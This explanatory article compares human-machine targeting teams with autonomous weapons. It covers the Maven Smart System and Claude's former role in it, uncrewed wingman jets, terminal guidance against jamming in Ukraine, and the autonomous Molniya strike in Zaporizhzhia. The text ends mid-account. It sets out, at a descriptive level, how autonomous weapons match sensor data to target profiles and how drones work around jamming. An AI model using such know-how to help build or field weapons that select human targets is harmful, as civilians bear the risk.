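# Human-machine teams and autonomous weapons: how militaries use AI in combat and what each use risks

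## What is the difference between a human-machine team and an autonomous weapon?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in combat in two main ways. In a human-machine team, people and AI systems share a combat task, and a person chooses or approves each target. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, also counts the use of AI in logistics, surveillance and cyber operations as military AI, but the two combat uses most directly affect who is killed.

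Militaries already use both. Intelligence staffs use software to search video for possible targets, and since 1980 warships have carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles without an operator's input. The two differ in whether a person or the machine chooses the particular target, which is one step in a longer process.

### One truck, step by step

This process, which militaries call the targeting cycle, runs from finding a possible target to identifying it, deciding whether to attack, attacking and assessing the result. The lawyer Aurel Sari describes NATO's version in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In the slow form, used for planned attacks, political leaders decide which sets of targets the military may consider, analysts build a file on each candidate, reviewers check it against the law and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire),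 and commanders rank what remains. For targets that appear without warning, NATO uses a faster form with seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a pickup truck beside a wall on the edge of a village. The army flying the drone is fighting a group that moves rockets in trucks like this one.

To *find* the truck is to notice it. An analyst watching the video can do that, and so can software. The US military's Project Maven, for example, uses computer vision to detect and label objects in video and satellite images. To *fix* the truck is to establish where it is and what it is. Software can compare its outline with stored descriptions of rocket carriers, or check the picture against other intelligence. Israel's Habsora system reportedly makes similar checks, such as confirming that a suspect phone is at a given address. If the truck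 drives off, a person or a program can *track* it.

In the *target* step, someone has to decide whether the long shape under the tarpaulin is a rocket or a drainpipe, who is in the house behind the wall, and whether a smaller bomb would spare them. Software can rank this truck against other possible targets and suggest a weapon, but in a human-machine team a person makes those decisions and gives the order. The crew can then *engage*, after confirming that the vehicle in front of them is the one their commander approved. They may leave the final approach to terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon to a target a person has already chosen. *Exploit* and *assess* come after the strike, when people or image-comparison software examine what it hit and whether further action is needed.

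Suppose the army sends an autonomous weapon instead. An officer marks out a few square kilometres, sets a two-hour limit and loads a target profile, which is a stored description (a shape, a heat signature, a class of object) that the weapon compares with its sensor data. Here the profile describes a pickup with a launcher in the back. The weapon circles until its software identifies the truck by the wall as a match, then dives at it, though nobody in the army has seen this truck.

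People still did much of the selecting, since they picked the area, the hours and the kind of vehicle. Sari therefore argues that target selection is never fully automatic, even in a truly autonomous weapon. That seems right, and it is why the phrase "the machine selects the target" causes so much confusion. The officer selected a category of target, and the weapon then selected the particular truck without anyone asking about the house.

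### What counts as a team

Most of the software in the first version of the story consists of decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and propose targets, weapons or plans to the people who decide. Such a system causes no physical damage itself, and Sari notes that at least one human decision comes between its output and an attack. Some of these tools leave the operator with an open choice, but that decision can also involve little more than confirming what the system proposes.

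A team can also include uncrewed vehicles, armed or unarmed. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence department, explains why armies want such teams. Armies lose equipment very fast in modern battle (Ukraine was reportedly losing over 10,000 drones a month in 2023), so they need large numbers of cheap uncrewed machines. Operators struggle to control that many at once, and jamming cuts the radio links, so the machines have to do more unaided. But AI at the time of the study still failed in surprising ways, and armies were unwilling to field weapons whose behaviour they could not predict, so they compromised by keeping people in charge of the machines.

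In the study's preface, Ladetto points out that human teammates share a goal and feel solidarity with one another, and asks whether "use" or "interaction" would describe the relationship with a machine better than "team". For most systems now in service, one of those words probably would. But "team" is still the common term, and its narrow sense, in which people and software divide the work and a person chooses the target, is enough to distinguish human-machine teams from autonomous weapons.

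Ukraine's newer interceptor drones show how much a machine can do under that arrangement. According to the defence ministry, an operator selects an incoming attack drone and orders the interceptor to engage it, and the interceptor can then guide itself to the target (Outlook India, 2026). Nearly all the flying is automatic, but a person chose the specific target, so this is a human-machine team with terminal guidance.

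### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats often describe these arrangements by the position of the human. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person watching it vetoes the attack. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody takes part after someone activates the weapon.

The labels are useful but can mislead, and Outlook India notes that they are not agreed legal categories. They describe a person's place in the process but not what that person can do. A supervisor with two seconds to veto an attack is "on the loop", and so is one with ten minutes and a clear picture of the situation. A weapon with more than one mode can also change label when it switches modes. Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on the subject, does not use the labels. Its nearest equivalent to "on the loop" is the "operator-supervised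 autonomous weapon system", which still counts as autonomous even though its operators can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. It contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which its users intend to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to them.

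Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends heavily on its intended use. A missile that can recognise tanks works as a semi-autonomous weapon if a gunner picks out one tank and fires at it. It works as an autonomous weapon if the gunner sends it to circle over a valley and hit whatever tank it finds.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon by what triggers the attack. After a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers a strike based on a generalised target profile, so the user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. The definition covers mines, which Directive 3000.09 excludes. It does not cover weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined. The ICRC treats decision-support software as a separate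 subject.

The newest description of autonomous weapons comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired a group of government experts, told a meeting preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* that the group had adopted the wording by consensus on 4 September 2026. The states call it a "characterisation", which commits them to less than a definition. In the chair's June draft, which Sari quotes, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines weapons with technological components and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its human operator.

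At the March session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that the word "identify", missing from earlier drafts, had been restored because several delegations regarded working out what an object is and choosing it for attack as distinct phases. Lawyers can argue about whether a weapon must then perform both phases alone to qualify as autonomous. Sari thinks this argument is misplaced because people and machines share both phases, and would instead ask how the operator and the system divide the work.

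Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair said the group had worked on the understanding that a weapon falls within the characterisation because of what it can do, whatever its designers' purpose or its primary function. On that reading, the tank-hunting missile would seem to be included even when the gunner aims it at one chosen tank. US practice is closer to this than it looks, because the Pentagon's approval rules for autonomous weapons also cover weapons that have both modes. Still, a government that wanted to keep a weapon out of the category could do so more easily under a test of intention than under a test of capability.

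The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, also counted a weapon as autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Without such a rule the category of autonomous weapons would be nearly empty, because someone always loads a target profile before launch, and a manufacturer could point to that person and call the weapon human-controlled. The chair's statement in September kept the rule in substance. If people name a class of targets and the system works out which objects in that class to attack, the weapon remains within the characterisation. The chair distinguished such a class from a specific group that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. There is little agreement on this subject, but the Pentagon draws the same line between a group and a type.

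### Autonomy without AI

None of these definitions mentions AI. A pressure mine can meet the ICRC's definition without a computer. Its sensor is a plate, its target profile is a weight, and the person who laid it may be hundreds of kilometres away when it explodes.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range, is the usual example of a more elaborate autonomous weapon. The US Navy introduced it in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to Sari, it searches for, detects and evaluates threats, tracks and fires at them, and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without an operator's input during the engagement. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the US government explained to the other CCW states that its definitions do not depend on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is, because what matters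 is that people rely on the weapon to select and engage targets.

AI widens the range of targets a weapon can search for. A missile skimming towards a warship is easy to describe in a target profile, and there are seldom civilians between the two. A truck carrying rockets is hard to tell from one carrying pipes. Machine learning makes it feasible to use an autonomous weapon against the rocket truck, so Sari expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of targets and places.

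### A working test

For most weapons a plain question sorts the two uses: did a person choose this particular target, and when?

| Weapon and use | Who chose the particular target, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air strike on a truck that software proposed | An officer, before the attack | Human-machine team |
| Interceptor drone sent at one incoming drone | The operator, before the drone guided itself in | Human-machine team with terminal guidance |
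| Missile sent to circle and hit any tank | The missile's software, after launch | Autonomous weapon |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, with a sailor watching | The gun's software, after activation; the sailor can only veto | Autonomous weapon under supervision |
| Mine | Nobody; whatever sets it off becomes the target | Autonomous weapon for the ICRC, outside the US directive |

The rows are points on a continuum. An officer who approves a target proposed by software every few seconds may be choosing each one only in a formal sense. As the human decision comes earlier or becomes less specific, a human-machine team gradually becomes an autonomous weapon.

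A Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 is hard to classify. According to Outlook India's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, human operators directed the drone to the station, and visual-recognition software on board then appears to have picked the exact object to hit, probably the propane tanks. Ukrainian officials and specialists based that view partly on the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. If the target was the station, a person chose it and the software only guided the drone on its final approach, but if the target was the tanks, the software chose it. Applying the test requires knowing how precisely the operators had specified what to hit, which has not been established.

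When a target is chosen matters because the facts can change before the strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. A person who chose the bus in the morning, or a profile that someone wrote last month, may be wrong about it by the afternoon.

### What the law asks of an attacker

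International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every use of force, with or without AI. Three of its duties come up constantly:

- *Distinction*: attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the latter.
- *Proportionality*: they must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.
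- *Precautions*: they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one and to spare civilians.

In a human-machine team, the time for these checks is clear: someone should carry them out before approving the strike on the truck. With an autonomous weapon, the timing is disputed. The ICRC holds that commanders must assess in advance whether each strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and the whole time it is active. The officer in the invented case would need good grounds to believe that any vehicle matching the profile, anywhere in the area during those two hours, would be a lawful target. Sari replies that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found one. On this view, some of the checking must happen after launch, and the weapon may be the only thing there to do it.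 Philosophers and diplomats discuss the same difficulty as meaningful human control, the demand that people not only switch a weapon on but also understand, foresee and be able to limit what it does.

### Five questions about risk

A threat profile describes how a military use of AI can cause harm. Drawing one up helps to judge how dangerous a weapon is, because knowing who chose the target does not show this. The profile is built by asking the same five questions about each use.

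In a human-machine team, an analyst may accept a wrong label because the software is usually right, a tendency known as automation bias. With an autonomous weapon, the error may come from a target profile that fits a farmer's pickup as well as a rocket carrier.

In a human-machine team, the officer who must approve a strike can stop it by refusing. Once an autonomous weapon is circling, a supervisor may be able to call it off, unless the radio link is down.

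A mistake can spread further through autonomous weapons than through a human-machine team. An officer who carelessly approves a strike might destroy one truck, but an army that loads a faulty target profile into five hundred weapons repeats the same mistake in all of them. Human-machine teams can also repeat mistakes, because faulty decision-support software can give many officers the same wrong information at once.

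Human-machine teams and autonomous weapons also differ in who can be held responsible for a mistake. If a human-machine team mistakenly strikes a truck carrying pipes, a court can at least begin with the officer who approved the strike. It is less obvious where to begin when an officer launches an autonomous weapon that works as designed and hits something the officer never saw.

**How do they affect escalation?** Suppose the truck belonged to the army of a neighbouring country that had so far stayed out of the war. That country's government would want to know whether anyone meant to hit the truck, and might have to decide how to respond before it could find out.

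## How do soldiers and AI systems fight together?

In a human-machine team, a person chooses the target, but that job varies widely between teams. A staff officer may pick from a list on a screen, far from the fighting. A fighter pilot may give orders to an uncrewed jet while flying their own. A drone operator near the front may have seconds to mark a vehicle before the video cuts out.

### Decision support: the Maven Smart System

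The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The project's best-known product is now the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the data company Palantir builds. The most detailed public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

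Much of the work Maven replaces is clerical. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images, and the Pentagon collects far more than that. Radar data, intercepted signals and documents used to arrive through separate systems in incompatible formats, and some analysts worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

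Maven first puts all of this on one map. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, compares the map to Google Earth for war. White dots mark objects, and each dot comes with information such as the object's coordinates, what it is and whether it is friendly.

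Computer-vision models then search the satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around each potential target. Analysts are supposed to check the labels. The system also ranks targets by importance and supplies their coordinates, according to a *Washington Post* report that The Decoder summarises.

Once a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. *The Guardian* reports that the recommendations also take account of stockpiles and of how a weapon performed against similar targets, and that software evaluates the legal grounds for the strike. The user orders the attack and watches the result in the same program. Pentagon staff previously needed eight or nine systems to do all this, and moved detections between them by hand.

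The person must therefore decide whether the label is right, whether to attack, with what, and when. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, insists in Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”* that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He also says AI can reduce work that took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds.

### Where Claude came in

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, was later added to Maven. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, and Claude went on to power Maven's language functions. Computer-vision models still detected the objects. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that a language model can process thousands of these detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts work out what an enemy intends. It also lets people ask questions about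 the data in ordinary English.

It is less clear how close Claude came to choosing targets. Military Times reported from Kyiv in March 2026 that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. CSIS, whose analysts reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation, gives a more detailed account in which Claude has a smaller role. CSIS describes tools for analysing documents, interactive assistants and a way to build small programs, and does not link Claude to the algorithm that ranks weapons. Both accounts could be right, since a user can ask an assistant that summarises detections which of them matter most.

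The system no longer uses Claude. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, and a Pentagon spokesperson then confirmed that the department had stopped using the company's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that military operations against Iran had relied on Claude until the week before, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia.

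### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. One of those strikes hit a school in the town of Minab, and Maven's role in that strike is disputed. By the third week, the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

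It is hard to say how much of this pace came from the software. Hitting 1,000 targets in a day also takes enough aircraft, missiles and tankers, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. Exercises in 2023 and 2024 give a cleaner comparison. In them, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the Iraq War. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000.

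A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but an officer didn't have to handle each one in that time, because many people worked at once and had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Sankar told CBS in October that planning 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That works out at about 14 seconds of one person's time per strike.

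In March, Sankar had given different numbers, saying that one person had done the work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks, while the old method had taken 50 to 100 people six months for half as many. On twelve-hour days, the newer pace is about five minutes per target, and even that is little time to find out who is inside a house. A company selling the system has an incentive to choose flattering comparisons, and these two do not fit together well. Both also describe planning, so other people may have reviewed the strikes afterwards.

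### How often the labels are right

In the most recent public figures, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Bloomberg published these Pentagon figures in 2024, and Military Times repeated them in 2026. They are probably out of date, because CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since then, although CSIS gives no new accuracy figures.

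A tool that is right 60% of the time can still be useful if it flags its doubtful cases, because analysts then know which ones to check more carefully. An experimental US Air Force targeting program failed to do this in 2021, when it was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, blamed the training data.

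CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement. That may be true where the software only saves people from walking between terminals. For its other uses, the claim needs evidence on how many wrong labels analysts now catch, which CSIS doesn't provide.

### A pilot and an uncrewed wingman

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. It carries extra sensors and missiles, and it can take risks that a pilot would otherwise have to take. The US Air Force is buying two models, whose prototypes are the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril.

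A pilot on the ground works the flight controls of older armed drones, but a pilot directing a CCA gives it a task and leaves the flying to its autonomy software. In October 2026 the Air Force announced that a pilot in the cockpit of an F-22 fighter had controlled a YFQ-44A this way for the first time. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level directives, which software on the drone turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Such a directive might be to fly ahead and search a stretch of sky, with the software choosing the route, height and speed. The Air Force has not disclosed the tasks or which software flew the aircraft, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The pilot controlled only one drone, so the test does not show how many a pilot could direct in a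 fight.

45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026) gives Anduril's account of the YFQ-44A drone's first live missile shot, on 15 July 2026. The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, meaning data on where a target was and where it was heading. An operator then ordered the aircraft to engage, and it fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. The operator was on the ground, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*.

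New Atlas also credits the software with seeking out the target, but the target was digital. The shot showed that the aircraft could carry out an order to fire, not that the software could find a real aircraft and tell it from an airliner.

In combat, the pilot would have little time to decide. Some versions of the AIM-120 missile can reach targets more than 100 kilometres away, and two jets flying towards each other at about the speed of sound cover that distance in less than three minutes. In that time, the pilot has to judge whether the target is hostile and whether to fire, while flying the fighter.

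The Air Force states in DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's major weapons programmes, says the tests confirm that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters".

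The two statements are consistent if the pilot picks one hostile aircraft and the software handles the launch. They would be less consistent if the parameters were a block of airspace and a type of aircraft, because the software would then choose the particular target, as an autonomous weapon does.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes them go through an approval process but does not ban them. This is less strict than some reports of the July test claimed. Those reports, including New Atlas's, said a human gave the order because US rules forbid autonomous weapon release. The promise that a human will order every CCA shot is a principle of this programme, so it would be easier to change than a law.

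The Air Force awarded the first production contracts in June 2026 and expected to buy more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). It has since set a goal of 500 aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 eventually.

The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November from an internal weapons bay, which helps keep the aircraft hard to see on radar. Rogoway (2026) notes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the YFQ-44A has no such bay. Both models were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

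The Air Force has ordered the jets a year before it expects to choose the software that will interpret a pilot's orders. Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to supply that software, and the Air Force plans to name one main supplier by summer 2027. A government-owned software standard should let one company's program fly another company's aircraft. Once the Air Force chooses the software, pilots may need to revise what they learn in this year's tests about how a CCA behaves.

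On 9 December 2025, Australia's Boeing-designed MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a real target drone in flight with an AIM-120 missile, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026). Turkey had fired a missile from its Kizilelma drone about two weeks earlier. The Australian shot is better evidence than the American one that such an aircraft can hit a target, though a target drone on a test range does not hide, jam radar or shoot back.

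### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine fly small attack drones into vehicles and trenches. The operator usually steers by live video from a camera on the drone. The video and steering commands travel by radio. The signal tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or houses and gets closer to the enemy's jammers. An operator can fly a drone for several kilometres without trouble and then lose it in the last few hundred metres.

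With terminal guidance, software on the drone flies that last stretch. The operator flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and marks it, typically by putting a box around it. The software stores the pattern inside the box, looks for the same pattern in the next video frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. It does this many times a second. The camera, computer and controls are all on board, so if jamming then cuts the link, the operator loses the picture but the drone continues its attack, hitting or missing the target a few seconds later.

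The operator decides what to attack and when to hand over control. The battery and video signal limit the time for these decisions, which may be a few minutes or a few seconds. After handing over control, the operator may still be able to break off the attack while the link holds. Once the link is lost, nobody can stop the attack, even if a civilian walks up to the vehicle.

Following a marked object is easier than what Maven's vision models do, because they have to identify an object, while the drone's software only has to find one that was on the screen a moment ago. The Pentagon's 60% figure therefore doesn't show how well a drone can follow a truck. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism of one military AI system often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. Terminal guidance can fail in its own ways. For example,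 smoke may hide the vehicle, or the software may switch to a similar one beside it.

How much terminal guidance raises the hit rate depends heavily on jamming. In a made-up example, jamming cuts the link on 70% of flights, and those all miss. Operators hit the target on two thirds of the rest, so the overall hit rate is 20%. If terminal guidance took over on the jammed flights and hit half the time, the rate would rise to 55%. Without jamming, terminal guidance would add much less.

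To measure how much terminal guidance helps, testers would need to compare the same crews' hit rates under the same jamming with the software on and off. No such test appears to be public. A claim that terminal guidance multiplies hits by some number means little without the place, the date and the strength of the jamming.

Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that software searching for targets on its own finds less than half of them because the rest are camouflaged. At Aero Center, an operator always orders the final strike, to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times also leaves that decision to a person.

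This judgement partly reflects the software available in early 2026. Matviyuk wants drones to depend less and less on their operators, and thinks automatic targeting already works in large offensives, where targets are in the open. If the software becomes able to recognise camouflaged targets, one practical reason for keeping the operator will weaken, but the concern for civilians will remain because recognising a vehicle does not show who is standing next to it.

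### Why armies want such teams

Armies want machines to do more unaided partly because of jamming and overloaded operators. Rickli and colleagues add that such machines can speed up operations and take on tasks that would endanger an army's own people.

Maven mainly offers speed. A CCA extends the reach of a crewed fighter's sensors and missiles, and losing one costs money but doesn't kill a pilot. Terminal guidance helps most against jamming. Because fewer drones are wasted, a crew should need fewer flights to destroy a given target, and so spend less time near the front.

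Speed can also save lives. If a rocket truck drives off while officers consult, it may fire that evening. Someone who sees all the intelligence on one map, including where civilians live, is less likely to overlook something than someone with a stack of printouts. A faster process could in principle also leave more time for checking.

But an army can also use the time it saves to attack more targets. Cukor estimated that analysis took only about 3% of the staff's time. If software gathers all the information, analysis becomes the only remaining delay, so a commander in a hurry can save time only by cutting it. Commanders could therefore cut back on human judgement even if they think it is important.

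*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly warns that as AI tools become routine, armed forces risk giving up human consideration for the sake of speed. The way people promote these systems adds to the pressure to move fast. Sankar presents one person planning 1,000 strikes in four hours as an achievement, and Al-Monitor quotes a speaker at a Palantir event as saying that cutting the process from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has cut the staff whose job is to slow the process down. Military Times, citing *Politico*, reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had removed about 90% of the workforce at its centre for protecting civilians and reduced Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

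For uncrewed aircraft and drones, the operator's need for a radio link causes as much trouble as the operator's slowness. The Air Force promises that an operator will keep command of a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) at all times, but a main reason for giving an aircraft autonomy is to let it work when communications fail. A small drone with terminal guidance avoids this problem because a person has already marked its target. A CCA that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target could hold its fire and fly home. That would keep the promise, but the pilot it supports would lose its help when they most need it. If the CCA instead attacked whatever fitted the parameters it already had, it would be an autonomous weapon.

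## How does an autonomous weapon find and attack a target?

A drone that loses its radio link before anyone has chosen a target can attack only if its software can detect objects, identify them and choose one without an operator. Weapons have done simple versions of this for decades, mostly against missiles and radars. The war in Ukraine has extended this to small drones with cameras, flying over towns.

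### From activation to attack

Once a person has activated the weapon, their judgement affects the attack only through the limits set beforehand on area, time and target profile, so it matters a great deal how tight those limits are. Even with the same weapon and target profile, an hour over a market town carries very different risks from an hour over open sea.

The weapon then scans its surroundings with a sensor, such as a radar, a camera, or a receiver that picks up other people's radar signals. The sensor limits what the weapon can take into account. A radar receiver cannot detect a school bus parked beside the radar, and a camera can show a truck but not who owns it.

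Next, software separates possible objects from the background (detection) and compares each one with the target profile. In older weapons, the profile is a short list of measurements that an engineer can read, such as the speed and heading of an incoming missile. In newer ones, it is part of a neural network, a program that has learned from thousands of images to tell classes of object apart. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as examples. Engineers don't write a definition of a military truck for the network, so there is no rule they can look up and check.

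The comparison usually produces a score, and someone has decided in advance how high the score must be to count as a match. A lower threshold means the weapon misses fewer real targets but attacks more things that are not targets. This engineering choice is also a decision about how much danger to civilians is acceptable, and someone may make it in an office months before the attack.

When several objects match, the weapon applies a further rule to choose one, such as the closest. It then fires or dives. A ship's gun can repeat the cycle moments later with its crew standing nearby, while a drone that explodes on impact attacks once, often where nobody can call it back.

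### Missiles, radars and trucks

The most widely accepted autonomous weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, rockets and shells. They have been part of the debate for at least a decade, as two presentations at the expert meeting for the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) dealt with missile and rocket defence. Few people want to ban them, because civilians are seldom in the way and a person would have no time to approve each shot. The Phalanx also stays with its crew, who can switch it off.

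Loitering munitions that home on radar signals have also long been in service. These weapons circle over an area until a target appears, then dive into it. Israel's Harpy, exported since the 1990s, waits for the signal of an air-defence radar. Its target profile is a pattern of radio waves, which is much easier to specify than a vehicle's appearance.

According to the ICRC, missiles, tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives "by nature", so they are much less likely than a bus carrying soldiers to have become civilian objects by the time of the strike. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targets of this kind.

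This reasoning applies to the target but not to what is near it. A Harpy's receiver cannot distinguish a radar in an empty field from one beside a hospital, so the person launching the Harpy has to know the area. The Harpy also searches far from its users, and for much longer than a ship's gun fires. It is therefore harder to justify than the gun, even though both attack military equipment.

Camera-guided drones trained to recognize classes of object have no such record of acceptance. A network trained to recognize trucks will also detect civilian trucks, which are the majority. A network trained to recognize people would have to distinguish fighters from civilians, and fighters who are surrendering from those who are not. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not run a significant risk of breaking the law. Both armies in Ukraine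 have nevertheless been testing these camera-guided drones.

### Why jamming pushes armies towards drones that choose

Terminal guidance gets a drone through jamming only if the operator has already marked a target. If the jammers reach far enough, or the drone has to fly deep behind the front, the operator loses the video feed before the target appears and can't mark it.

An army has a few ways around jamming. It can give the drone coordinates, which works for a fuel depot but not for a truck that has moved since morning. It can connect the drone to its pilot by fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but limits the drone's range. Or it can equip the drone with software that finds the target on arrival. 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* relays the technology site Ars Technica's view that Russian jamming increasingly forces drones to navigate and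 recognise targets themselves.

Navigating and recognising a target are different abilities. Ukraine jams satellite navigation, and Russia's V2U attack drone gets round this by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A drone that did only this would navigate by itself, but a person would still have chosen its target.

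Besides jamming, the danger to pilots and the number of drones push militaries toward autonomy. Drone pilots have become prime targets, as Kramer notes, and a drone that needs no pilot puts no pilot at risk. A Pentagon official expected Ukraine to build 6 to 7 million small attack drones in 2026, according to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*, and training enough people to fly them all would be hard.

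In an interview, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, called autonomous weapons the new nuclear weapons and argued that they would protect the countries that have them. Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци*, which reproduces the interview, also reports resistance in the army, where some commanders thought a rapid move to uncrewed fighting had little to do with conditions in the muddy trenches.

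### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six Russian drones flew towards Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city 14 kilometres from the front. One of them killed three people. It was a Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone that looks like a model aeroplane. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), the Molniya began as a "garage"-level project of civilian engineers and volunteers, and Russia scaled up such designs only after they had worked in battle.

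This Molniya was heading for a petrol station. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Bubynets tried to run and died after reaching hospital.

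Seven weeks later Kramer reported in *The New York Times* that no pilot had been flying the drone. Operators had programmed it to travel to that petrol station. Once it was close, its onboard software selected the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. Kramer's sources were drone experts, the forensic team that examined the wreckage, and Ukrainian commanders, including Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who runs the city's air defences.

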